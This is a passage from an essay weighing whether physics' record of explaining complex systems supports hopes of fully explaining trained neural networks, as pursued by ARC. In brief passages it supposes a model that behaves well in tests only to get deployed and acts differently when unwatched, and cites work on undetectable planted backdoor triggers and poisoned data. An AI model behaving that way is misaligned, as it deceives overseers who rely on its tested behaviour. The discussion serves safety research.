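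*40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) describes three schools of thought about how electrons pair in cuprates. The first holds that ripples in the pattern of electron spins bind the pairs, as atomic vibrations do in lead. Anthony Leggett objected that the ripples come from the same electrons that are pairing, so the attraction should weaken as more of them pair. The second argues that repulsion alone can produce pairs if the partners avoid each other in the right way. That argument is clear only for weak repulsion, and the repulsion in cuprates is strong. The third, which Anderson favoured, relies on superexchange, in which electrons on neighbouring atoms lower their energy by pointing their spins in opposite directions, which lets them hop between the atoms. Bathinda finds it hard to see how superexchange could also explain the other families of unconventional superconductors,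 which resemble the cuprates in many ways.

Quanta Magazine's *High-Temperature Superconductivity Understood at Last* (2022) described an experiment that seemed to confirm superexchange as the explanation. Séamus Davis's group studied a cuprate whose layers are naturally wavy, so the energy an electron needs to hop varies from place to place. The group found fewer electron pairs where hopping took more energy, and the relationship closely matched a prediction that André-Marie Tremblay's group had made the year before. Ali Yazdani, a physicist at Princeton, cautioned that hopping energy and the number of pairs might vary together for some other reason, and said the real test would be to use superexchange to design a better superconductor.

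Four years later, Royal Holloway's *Untangling the dynamics of superconducting pairs* (2026) still called the pairing mechanism an open question. It announced a new calculation by a team that includes Tremblay. In the team's model, pairing comes entirely from slow, short-range spin fluctuations, and superexchange produces the attraction. If that is also true of real cuprates, two of Bathinda's three schools are more similar than they appear.

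Even a drastically simplified model of a cuprate is hard to solve. In the Hubbard model, electrons on a square grid can hop to a neighbouring site with strength $t$ or diagonally with strength $t'$, and two electrons on the same site raise the energy by $U$. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) reports that, with strong repulsion, no diagonal hopping and one electron missing for every eight sites, numerical methods give the same result, in which the missing electrons form insulating stripes. With diagonal hopping, results have differed between methods and between groups using the same method.

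Rende, Viteritti and Georges (2026), in *Superconductivity in the t-t' Hubbard Model from Symmetry-Preserving Neural-Network Quantum States*, represented the electrons' state with a neural network that treats every site alike. They found superconductivity at one setting in the range that matters for cuprates. On a 16 by 16 grid, their state has an energy of −0.7441 per site, in units of $t$, compared with −0.7430 for the best earlier state, which had stripes. A calculation must therefore be accurate to about 0.1% to distinguish a superconductor from a state with little or no superconductivity. Their result is good evidence about that setting, but Bathinda thinks a faithful model of the cuprates must include the oxygen atoms, which this model omits.

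In October 2026, Engineers Online's *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (2026) reported that researchers had identified the mechanism of high-temperature superconductivity after a 40-year search, but only in one family of materials. The same month, McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (2026) described evidence about the pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron states that sets in above the critical temperature of many cuprates. The pseudogap seems to compete with superconductivity, though some theorists had thought it was a precursor. Physicists are making progress, but at the end of 2026 they have several well-developed mechanisms for high-temperature superconductivity and no agreement on one that covers all the families.

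### Glass

A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes a glass. Its molecules look about as disordered as before but take enormously longer to rearrange. Physicists usually write the time this takes as

$$\tau=t_0\,e^{E/T}$$

where $t_0$ should be roughly the time of one molecular vibration, $T$ is the temperature and $E$ is an energy barrier in the same units. With a fixed barrier, halving the temperature squares $\tau/t_0$, for example from a thousand to a million. In many liquids $\tau$ grows faster than that, so the barrier must rise as the liquid cools.

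*The Glass Transition* (Pica Ciamarra, 2026) reviews attempts to explain why a liquid's motion slows down as it cools towards a glass. An older theory accounts for the first part of the slowdown but predicts that the liquid will freeze completely at a temperature where it still flows. Several mature theories address colder liquids. According to random first-order transition theory, the liquid runs out of alternative arrangements, so ever larger regions have to rearrange together. According to dynamic facilitation theory, a region can move only when mobility reaches it from nearby, so the liquid slows down as small mobile spots become scarcer. Elastic theories hold that the liquid becomes stiffer, so a molecule needs more energy to push its neighbours aside.

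All of these fit the measured times well, so a good fit does little to show which is right. Pica Ciamarra complains that theorists have often responded to new data by refitting their parameters, which preserves the agreement without testing the mechanism. He proposes two stricter tests. One is to fix a law's parameters in the range where it works and check whether it still holds outside that range. The other is to separately measure the quantities a theory relies on and check whether they give the right barrier.

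Dynamic facilitation does badly on the first test. It leads to the law

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{\tau_o}=J^2\left(\frac1T-\frac1{T_o}\right)^2$$

where $T_o$ is the temperature at which the slowdown begins, $\tau_o$ is the value of $\tau$ there, and $J$ depends on the liquid. The law fits more than fifty liquids, and it implies that the effective barrier keeps growing. In simulations of two model liquids at lower temperatures, the barrier levelled off and stayed constant while $\tau$ rose a hundredfold in one liquid and ten-thousandfold in the other. Pica Ciamarra concludes that the mechanism behind the law cannot be a universal explanation. The simulations held the liquid's volume constant, however, whereas experimenters usually hold the pressure constant, so the law may survive for many real liquids.

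Random first-order transition theory has yet to account for the values of $t_0$ implied by its best fits. These range from about $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-23}$ seconds, while a typical molecular vibration takes about $10^{-13}$ seconds. The values come from long extrapolations and do not refute the theory.

In the most encouraging result, researchers directly measured the energies of small local rearrangements in one simulated liquid. As the liquid cooled, those energies rose by the same amount as the barrier, with no adjustable parameters. This gives the change in the barrier but not its size, and nobody knows how many other liquids behave the same way. Pica Ciamarra warns that there may be no single mechanism of glass formation. In that case, findings about one glass might not hold for others, as with Norton's wax and unlike his bismuth.

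Simulated glass is a hard case for Christiano's claim that people have eventually understood essentially every computational experiment. Its particles follow a simple known rule, much like the billiard balls on a table in his own example. Anyone can measure how long the particles take to rearrange, but theorists disagree about why it takes that long. Several incompatible theories agree approximately with the simulations after fitting. A defender could say that approximate agreement is all Christiano asks for, but at most one of these theories can be right about why the rearrangement takes so long.

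### The iron-molybdenum cofactor

Nitrogenase is the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The reaction takes place at the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphurs and a carbon. Crystallographers know where all the atoms are, but chemists still debate how the electrons are arranged and how the reaction proceeds.

The standard model of the cofactor includes 113 of its electrons in 76 orbitals, each of which can hold two. That allows about $3.6\times10^{35}$ arrangements, more than $10^{20}$ times as many as in the largest full configuration interaction calculation. The cofactor became a common benchmark for future quantum computers because some researchers thought no ordinary computer could calculate its lowest energy to chemical accuracy.

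Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's lowest energy on ordinary computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. Each iron atom behaves like a small magnet, and there are 35 patterns in which three point against the other four. Allowing 18 ways to place three extra electrons among the irons, and five orbitals for each, gives $35\times18\times5^3=78{,}750$ candidates. Zhai and colleagues realised that each low-energy state is largely simple and close to one of these candidates. The hard part was finding the candidates with the lowest energies. They discarded most candidates using fast methods, then studied the best few with more accurate methods, including coupled cluster theory with groups of up to four electrons. Two methods, each with some extrapolation, gave nearly the same energy, with a cautious uncertainty of 1.25 kcal/mol.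 The best energy in an earlier study had been off by about 63 kcal/mol.

This success supports the optimists, because a calculation that had seemed to need a new type of computer became feasible once chemists noticed structure in the problem. But the calculation did not explain how nitrogenase works. It isn't accurate enough to determine which of several magnetic patterns has the lowest energy, the model simplifies the surrounding protein, and Zhai and colleagues describe the energy as only a starting point for working out the reaction. A fair count should therefore record the energy of the standard model as solved and the catalytic mechanism as open.

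### What mathematicians have proved impossible, or nearly so

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, though nobody has proved it.

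In 1982 Francisco Barahona showed that finding the lowest-energy state of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard. A spin glass is an Ising model in which some links favour agreement and others disagreement:

$$E=-\sum_{\text{links}}J_{ij}\,s_is_j,\qquad J_{ij}=\pm1$$

If four spins sit in a square, with three links that favour agreement and one that favours disagreement, no arrangement satisfies all four links. Eight of the 16 possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy, each leaving one link unsatisfied. In a large block, such conflicts overlap, and removing one tends to create another elsewhere. Barahona also showed that the lowest-energy arrangement can be found efficiently on a flat grid with no magnetic field, so a small change in the problem can make it tractable.

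Schuch and Verstraete (2007; journal version 2009), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved the corresponding result for $F$, the universal rule that gives the electrons' energy from their density. Computing $F$ is QMA-hard. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, is the class of questions for which a quantum computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes", which may itself be a quantum state. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) defines the problem's inputs as the number of electrons $N$, a density, a trial energy, and an error tolerance that shrinks as a power of $N$.

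They first showed that finding the lowest energy of a Hubbard model with a separate magnetic field at each site is QMA-hard, by encoding other QMA problems in the pattern of fields. They then pointed out that anyone who could compute $F$ efficiently could find that lowest energy by searching over densities. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) notes that this leaves open whether the problem is as hard for electrons without such contrived fields. Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues largely settled that question in 2021 by proving hardness for electrons restricted to a fixed set of orbitals.

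Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a stronger kind of limit in 2015. A material has a spectral gap if its next energy level stays at least a fixed amount above the lowest one however large the sample becomes. They showed that the existence of a gap is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every material, even with unlimited time and an exact description of the forces. Their proof uses theoretical two-dimensional materials whose lowest-energy state encodes the steps of a computer program, so whether there is a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The theorem applies only in the limit of infinite size, since a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite sample.

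These theorems rule out general methods, or make them very unlikely, but they do not show that any particular material is inexplicable. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* compares such limits to a wall, which a worst-case proof shows to exist without showing how far away it is. Skala can predict the energies of ordinary molecules to within about 1 kcal/mol without contradicting Schuch and Verstraete, because it does not have to work for every possible density. There is also a physical reason to expect easier cases in nature. A real spin glass gets stuck as it cools and does not reach its lowest energy, so materials that do reach their lowest energy are probably ones where it is easier to find.

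Physicists can also change the question from individual samples to averages. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi worked out the average lowest energy per spin of a large spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other, and Michel Talagrand proved the formula in 2006. This aggregate theory gives the energy of a typical sample very accurately without identifying its arrangement of spins.

### Wolfram's conjecture

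Since the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can predict their behaviour with much less work than simulating every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only if it and its right neighbour were both white. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for proving whether or not the middle cell's colour after $n$ steps can be found with substantially less than $n$ units of work.

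Irreducibility in Wolfram's general sense is a conjecture, and failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there is none. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its neighbours was black. This rule also grows an intricate pattern from a single cell, but checking whether a binomial coefficient is odd gives the colour of any cell at any step.

Even an irreducible system may have a good coarse description. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of such systems, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, into blocks and found simple rules for how some of the blocks evolve. About half of the cells in the middle column of Rule 30 are black, as one would expect from an ARC-style heuristic argument. For a neural network, the computation needed for a single run is rarely the problem. Researchers want facts about a vast number of possible runs,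 and those facts could have an explanation even if each run were irreducible.

### When worst cases matter for a network

Training neural networks shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case but feasible in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-hard even for a network of three neurons. Gradient descent still trains networks with trillions of parameters, because it does not have to fit every possible set of examples. Explaining networks might likewise be hard in general but feasible for the ones that training produces.

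This reply works best when a researcher wants an estimate of average behaviour on typical inputs. ARC gave up on proofs about large networks for a related reason. A proof has to account for every interaction between the parts, including incidental ones. For example, suppose one neuron detects curves in an image and feeds a second curve detector. To prove that the second follows the first, a researcher would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. In a heuristic argument, the researcher assumes no such neuron exists until somebody finds one. With ARC's support, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network that picks the largest of several numbers. ARC's own heuristic estimates for the same network were much closer to its true accuracy than those bounds.

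The reply is much weaker when the question is about the worst case. Someone who asks whether any input would make a model behave dangerously cannot rely on typical inputs, especially if attackers are searching for unusual ones. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that questions of this form are NP-complete for ReLU networks. The reply also fails if someone has designed the network to resist inspection. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a trigger that no efficient test will reveal in some kinds of model.

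Even if training is honest and only average behaviour needs explaining, a network that gradient descent finds easily may still be hard to explain. A cryptographic hash function is a short program that scrambles its input so well that the output looks random. ARC would not expect to do better than treating that output as random, and would count this as a good explanation. As with an untrained network, the explanation would give the right averages but would not predict any particular output.

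Physicists learned which materials are tractable by studying thousands of them. Nobody has comparable experience with large trained networks, so the claim that typical networks are much easier to analyze than the worst case is plausible but mostly untested. Undecidability is a smaller concern, since a single pass through a network always finishes. It matters only when a model can write and reread notes without limit, because the system can then act as a general-purpose computer.

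### Which problems enter the record

Scientists prefer problems they have some hope of solving, and the biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose scientists can explain 90% of the easier half of all complex systems and 20% of the harder half. They would then have a 55% chance of explaining a system picked at random. If they spend 90 of every 100 attempts on the easier half, they will succeed 83 times. If textbooks then include every success but only one failure in five, readers will see a success rate of about 96%.

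Unlike the systems in textbooks, neural networks were not selected for being easy to understand. Developers choose them because they perform well, and someone who has to judge a particular model cannot study an easier one instead. This is a serious objection to using the textbook record as a guide to networks, though some selection favors hard problems. Physicists kept working on superconductivity through decades of failure because it mattered, and researchers talk far more about famous open problems than about the many small ones that were solved quickly.

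Optimists can also count every unsolved problem as a future success. In *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, Hiroi (2026) admits that understanding of the cuprates is still fragmented but believes that the explanation will turn out to be fairly simple, like BCS theory. That hope is reasonable for someone working on the problem, but it shouldn't be counted as further evidence from science's record, because it is already based on that record.

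### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start from a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. One candidate is the list of important problems in physics that Vitaly Ginzburg published in 1971 and revised for decades. Anyone using it would need to follow every item, including those that physicists quietly abandoned, and count closely related successes as one.

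The count would also need a fixed standard of explanation, as the Kondo effect shows. Physicists have known since the 1930s that metals containing a few magnetic atoms can resist current more strongly as they become very cold. Jun Kondo found the reason in 1964, but his formula broke down at the lowest temperatures, and Kenneth Wilson solved that part of the problem in 1975. Balogh (2026) reports in *Évtizedes rejtélyt oldottak meg a fizikusok, áttörés jöhet a szuperanyagok kutatásában* that researchers at Caltech and Yale have now calculated the effect with high accuracy in real materials for the first time. The explanation took about 30, 40 or 90 years, depending on which of these results counts as the explanation.

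A fair count would also need a deadline. If that were 40 years from discovery, the cuprates would count as a failure, but so would ordinary superconductivity, which took 46 years to explain. Recording how long each problem took to solve, or how long it has been open so far, and estimating the chance of success within 5, 20 or 50 years would be more informative. People could then compare those estimates with the time available for understanding a network.

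Researchers could recognize some failures before a deadline. A law fails if they fix it in advance and it breaks down in a new range, as the facilitation law did in two simulated liquids. A mechanistic explanation fails, for ARC's purposes, if using it takes as much work as running the system. Christiano offers a similar test for the search for explanations in the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, where he says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does. Abandoning one method would be little evidence about whether explanations exist, but if ARC had to abandon every method it tried, that should count against the claim that explaining networks is not much harder than training them.

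## Whether neural networks resemble the systems physics has explained

If Norton is right about induction, the record in physics supports optimism about understanding networks only if networks share whatever made it possible to explain metals and magnets. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, attributes the success of physics to sparsity, meaning that a theory has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it can predict. Roberts, a theoretical physicist who also studies deep learning, thinks networks must have sparse descriptions too, but not in terms of their weights.

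### Why physics is simple

Roberts counts the ways in which the parts of a system could interact. Take 100 spins on a ten-by-ten grid, with opposite edges joined so that every spin has four neighbours. In the most general theory, every group of two or more spins has its own interaction, and a physicist has to measure the strength of each one. Restricting the theory shortens the list:

| Which spins interact | Strengths to measure |
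|---|---|
| Any group | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| Groups of two, three or four | about 4.1 million |
| Neighbouring pairs | 200 |
| Neighbouring pairs, all with the same strength | 1 |

With $N$ spins, the first number grows as $2^N$, the second as $N^4$ and the third as $N$, while the last stays at 1. The most general theory would be a useless lookup table, because a physicist would have to do nearly every possible experiment to fill in its parameters. The most restricted theory is the Ising model, which predicts everything about the grid from one measurement.

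Roberts applies similar reasoning to learning. There are 512 possible black-and-white pictures with nine pixels, and $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$, ways to sort them into two categories. If all these ways were equally likely, knowing the right category for some pictures would not help classify the rest. Computer scientists call this the no-free-lunch theorem. Networks can correctly classify pictures that were not in their training data, so the tasks they learn must have structure. Roberts takes this as a reason to expect that researchers can find a sparse description of what networks do.

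A simple theory of a neural network would have to use variables other than its weights. GPT-3's parameters fill about 700 gigabytes, and Roberts says that the best way to predict the model's output from them is to run it. Physical systems can also be much simpler to describe in some variables than in others. Superconductivity, for instance, is much simpler in terms of pairs of electrons than single electrons. For neural networks, Roberts proposes using the correlations between a network's outputs on different inputs, which become very simple when the layers are infinitely wide. But these correlations are averages over many random starting weights, so they lead to a theory of networks in aggregate rather than of any one network.

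Roberts gives a good reason to think that networks contain structure, but the argument sets no limit on how long a description of that structure would be. A billion-entry description of a language model would be sparse by Roberts's definition, since the model can respond to vastly more than a billion texts. ARC could use a description that long even though no person could read it.

Physics also looks simple partly because of the questions physicists ask. Roberts points out that they can probe only a small region at a time, and that an experiment correlating a large fraction of a system's parts would mean nothing to them. People who study networks can't always limit themselves to questions about small regions. For example, whether a model would deceive its users might depend on activity spread across the whole network.

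### Comparing networks with metals and magnets

| Feature | Metals and magnets | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Known laws | Yes, but too hard to solve for many particles | Yes, and a computer can run them |
| Measurement | Partial and indirect | Complete and exact |
| Identical parts | The same particles and the same interactions | The same arithmetic but different weights |
| Locality | Often | From layer to layer, but seldom within a layer |
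| Symmetry | Limits how the system can behave | Mostly shows which weights are interchangeable |
| Separation of scales | In superconductors, but not at critical points | No clear gap in language data |
| Few relevant quantities | Yes | For some averages, but not for learned facts |

We know the laws governing a neural network better than those of any physical system, and we can measure the network more fully. The groups that studied superconductivity in mercury in 1950 needed separate isotopes to change only the mass of its atoms. In a network, a researcher can change one weight, leave all the others as they were, and repeat the run exactly.

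**Identical parts.** Every neuron does the same kind of arithmetic, but the weights differ. The links in a spin glass also differ, but they do so at random, which let Parisi calculate the glass's average energy. The weights of an untrained network also differ at random. Training adjusts them together, so they are neither equal nor independent, and averaging over them would discard what the network has learned. Networks do reuse some weights. Many image networks apply one small set at every position in a picture, and a language model applies the same weights to every token. Roberts likens this reuse to the laws of physics being the same everywhere. Even so, the largest language models have trillions of separate parameters.

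Interactions in a neural network are less local than in Ising's chain, where a physicist can sum out a spin by considering only its two neighbours. A neuron in a large network often takes input from thousands of others, and a language model can draw on any earlier token when it processes a new one. Many influences are still manageable if only their average matters, as with Schrieffer's pair states, and this is roughly true of a wide network before training. After training, a few inputs may matter much more than the others and depend on one another. Physicists also find this case, between a few neighbours and an average over many, hard.

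**Symmetry.** Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a positive weight $w$, applies ReLU, and passes on the result multiplied by $v$. Doubling $w$ and halving $v$ leaves the output unchanged. Simon and colleagues explain that a symmetry of this kind gives a quantity that training conserves, much as symmetries in physics give conserved energy and momentum. Here the loss depends only on the product $p=vw$. If training takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

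$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-v\,\frac{d\mathcal L}{dp},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-w\,\frac{d\mathcal L}{dp}$$

so $w^2$ and $v^2$ both change at the rate $-2vw\,d\mathcal L/dp$, and $w^2-v^2$ stays constant. Ordinary training takes larger steps and breaks this law slightly, in ways that theorists can predict.

This is the kind of exact result physicists like, but it reveals little about what a network has learned. A magnet's symmetry is more informative because it removes the odd powers of $m$ from Landau's free energy, which limits how the magnet can behave. Tasks have similar symmetries, but networks may learn them only approximately. In ARC's two-number task, adding the same amount to both numbers never changes the right answer. The hand-made network respects this symmetry exactly. The trained one respects it only approximately and makes errors as a result, which a theorist who assumed exact symmetry would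 not have predicted.

**Scales and relevant quantities.** Simon and colleagues note that word frequencies in many languages follow a power law called Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the word ranked $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. If a language has a million words, the most common 1,000 then make up 52% of all text, and each tenfold increase in the length of the list adds another 16 percentage points. The list has no natural cutoff after which the remaining words can be ignored. Magnets at a critical point have no natural cutoff either, but the same rule describes them at every scale. Zipf's law predicts how often rare words occur but not what they mean, so a language model has to learn their meanings word by word.

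A few quantities are enough for some purposes. Scaling laws, for example, predict a network's average loss from its size and the amount of training data.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

The most important difference between a magnet and a language model is that the model's parameters store facts about the world, many of which do not follow from one another. The links in Ising's chain are identical, so measuring one is enough, but knowing the capital of Australia does not help anyone work out the capital of Canada. A full account of the model therefore has to include a great many separate facts or get them from the training data.

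*You Are What You Eat* (2025) is a position paper on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It argues that developers who want to shape a model through its data need to know how the data shapes the model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. The paper considers the objection that this knowledge may be unattainable, but maintains that a shallow, empirical understanding is unlikely to be safe enough.

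Matolcsi's critique of ARC uses GPT-2, an early language model, to illustrate the problem. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 outputs "Obama". A historian could explain why people so often write those words together, starting with the 2008 election and working backwards. GPT-2 contains none of that explanation, only the empirical regularity that the words occur together.

Matolcsi worried that other behaviours might end up in the same category. If a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, someone could call this another regularity from the training data and look no further. But a model might behave well in tests because it is trustworthy, or because it seeks power and has worked out that good behaviour will help it get deployed. An explanation that stopped at the regularity would not distinguish between these two cases.

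Matolcsi also saw a drawback in trying to explain everything. A model might contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the fact that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never find the reasons for the model's decisions.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer tries to explain one behaviour at a time. It now wants a single explanation of the whole network, with about as many parameters as the network itself, that a computer could use to answer typical questions about the network. The explanation could leave out details that have no structure, because the computer could deal with them by spending longer on its estimates. ARC would then only have to choose which facts about the outside world to include, and it hopes to include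 roughly the ones the model has learned.

ARC would separate those facts from the rest by assuming simple facts about the data and deriving the network's behaviour from them and the weights. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", and a tiny part of the network stores it. Christiano argues that "this model behaves well when asked" is a very complicated fact, because nobody could state it fully without describing the model. No sensible method for learning about the data would start by assuming it.

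ARC's Winer adds a reason for treating data and models differently. Researchers can learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help only by counting, and they can trust the count because nothing has optimised the world to fool them. Training, however, has optimised the model's weights to make its behaviour look good, so a count of how often the model behaved well is less trustworthy.

This answers Matolcsi's worry in principle. Whatever facts ARC grants about the data, it must still derive what the model does, so it can't assume the model behaves well. The distinction is clearest for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning procedure and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce all its weights, so there are no outside facts to grant. But AlphaZero is still complex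 and hard to explain, and Winer describes many of ARC's ideas about how to point out structure in networks as half-baked.

For language models, the reply is still only a plan. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data. In the simplest case ARC has considered, the inputs come from a bell curve with an unknown average. Researchers estimate the average from samples and then calculate what the network does over the whole curve, which is more accurate than running the network on the same samples. Nobody has a description of human writing that is as convenient as a bell curve.

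Simple facts about the data could also bear on whether a model is dangerous. Human writing describes many people who behave well only when someone is watching. A model has to represent this pattern to predict text, and ARC's derivation would have to show whether the model only represents it or also behaves that way. Winer's reason for trusting the data also has exceptions. He mentions deliberately poisoned data. Text written by other AI models could be another exception, since training has also optimised their outputs to look good.

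### Whether different networks learn the same things

Physicists can learn about many fluids by studying a few, because fluids share critical exponents. If separately trained networks developed the same internal structure, explaining one would help explain the others. There are signs that networks do develop shared structure. For example, Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

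In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as neural networks improve, their representations (the patterns of activity they produce in response to inputs) become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The proposed reason is that the networks are all converging on the same model of reality. They found that better language models did have representations more similar to those of vision models.

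*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using several measures of similarity. One, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Another compares only nearest neighbours. It takes the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model and counts how many of their captions are among the ten closest to that image's caption in the language model. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

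Larger models can score higher on such measures even if their representations are not converging. Centred kernel alignment gives wide layers high similarity scores when there are few test items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 40-layer models have 1,600 chances of a lucky match, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

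The correction reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how well one cloud of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. However, the two reduced correlations are still above zero.

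*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others are global and depend on distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. This measure joins all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links the two trees share. The trees also became more alike as the models improved. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, agreement fell and the trend flattened, for both the trees and local neighbours. This evidence suggests that models converge on which items are related, but not on how far apart they are.

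However, the tree measure is only partly global. A shortest tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the agreement between trees must therefore be the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues already found.

Universality is much less well understood in neural networks than in physics. Physicists can calculate critical exponents and check them against experiments. Nobody has a comparable theory of which relations different networks must share, and Gröger and colleagues call the reason for the convergence an open question. Any network that performs well may have to represent two pictures of cats as similar because the pictures are similar. If so, that would help researchers apply some findings from one network to another. But physicists cannot use universality to predict the temperature at which a particular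 metal loses its magnetism, and researchers may likewise learn little from shared neighbours about whether a particular model is honest.

### Organisms, brains and computer chips

Biology offers another comparison. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to be the physics of deep learning, and they see mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They also compare the similarities among networks to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar solutions to similar problems. Like training, evolution produces working parts that no one designed. Biologists have explained many such parts but have no complete account of any animal.

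Computer programs and chips resemble networks in a different way, because they follow exact rules and researchers can inspect every part. People understand them well because engineers designed them in modules with known purposes. Studying one without the design is harder. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about studying a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each, and listen for a statistically significant buzz.

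Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran an experiment much like the one in the joke. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 main transistors, and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. They could check their results because engineers know how the chip works.

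First they disabled the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some of the transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

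Other methods gave equally misleading results. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in small areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method summarised all the transistors' activity in six patterns and did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of this came close to an engineering student's understanding of how a processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

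The experiment shows that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding, even when the system is small and an explanation is known to exist. This weakens the argument that networks should be easy to explain because researchers can measure everything in them. But it is not evidence that networks lack explanations, because the methods were at fault. Jonas and Kording think their results would have been more meaningful if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known to look for circuits that add. Researchers can make a network repeat an operation by choosing its inputs. Knowing which circuits to look for is harder, because no engineer can tell them what the network should contain.

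### How the verdict depends on the comparison

| Compared with | What networks have in common with it | What networks lack | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals and magnets | Known laws and very many parts | Equal interactions and a short list of relevant quantities | Good theories of averages |
| Simple computational experiments | Exact rules and complete access | Small size | Mechanistic explanations, if the methods can cope with the size |
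| Chips and software | Exact rules and parts that do useful work | A designer's plan | An explanation may exist, but it could be hard to recover |
| Organisms | Working parts that nobody designed | Nothing that makes them obviously harder to study | Many partial explanations and no complete one |
| Brains | Learned abilities spread over many parts | The difficulty of measuring living tissue | Slow progress, unless better access makes a large difference |

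Choosing a comparison because its record is encouraging would be circular. The choice should depend on what someone wants to explain. Physics is a reasonable guide for predicting how average loss changes during training, because that question concerns a few quantities and many similar parts. The second premise of the track-record argument is plausible for such questions.

The argument from science's record is much less secure when the goal is an exhaustive explanation of one trained model. The case for such an explanation rests mainly on Christiano's examples from mathematics and simple computations, which have exact rules but contain far less learned structure than a large network. None of these comparisons includes a large trained or evolved system that scientists have explained completely.

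## Physics-style theories of how networks learn

If physics is a good guide to a network's average behaviour, theorists who borrow its methods should have results by now. Simon and thirteen colleagues argue that they do in an essay published in April 2026 and revised in November. Despite the essay's confident title, they claim only that a theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics". It would use coarse statistics, such as the average loss, to describe how training changes a network, and would make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

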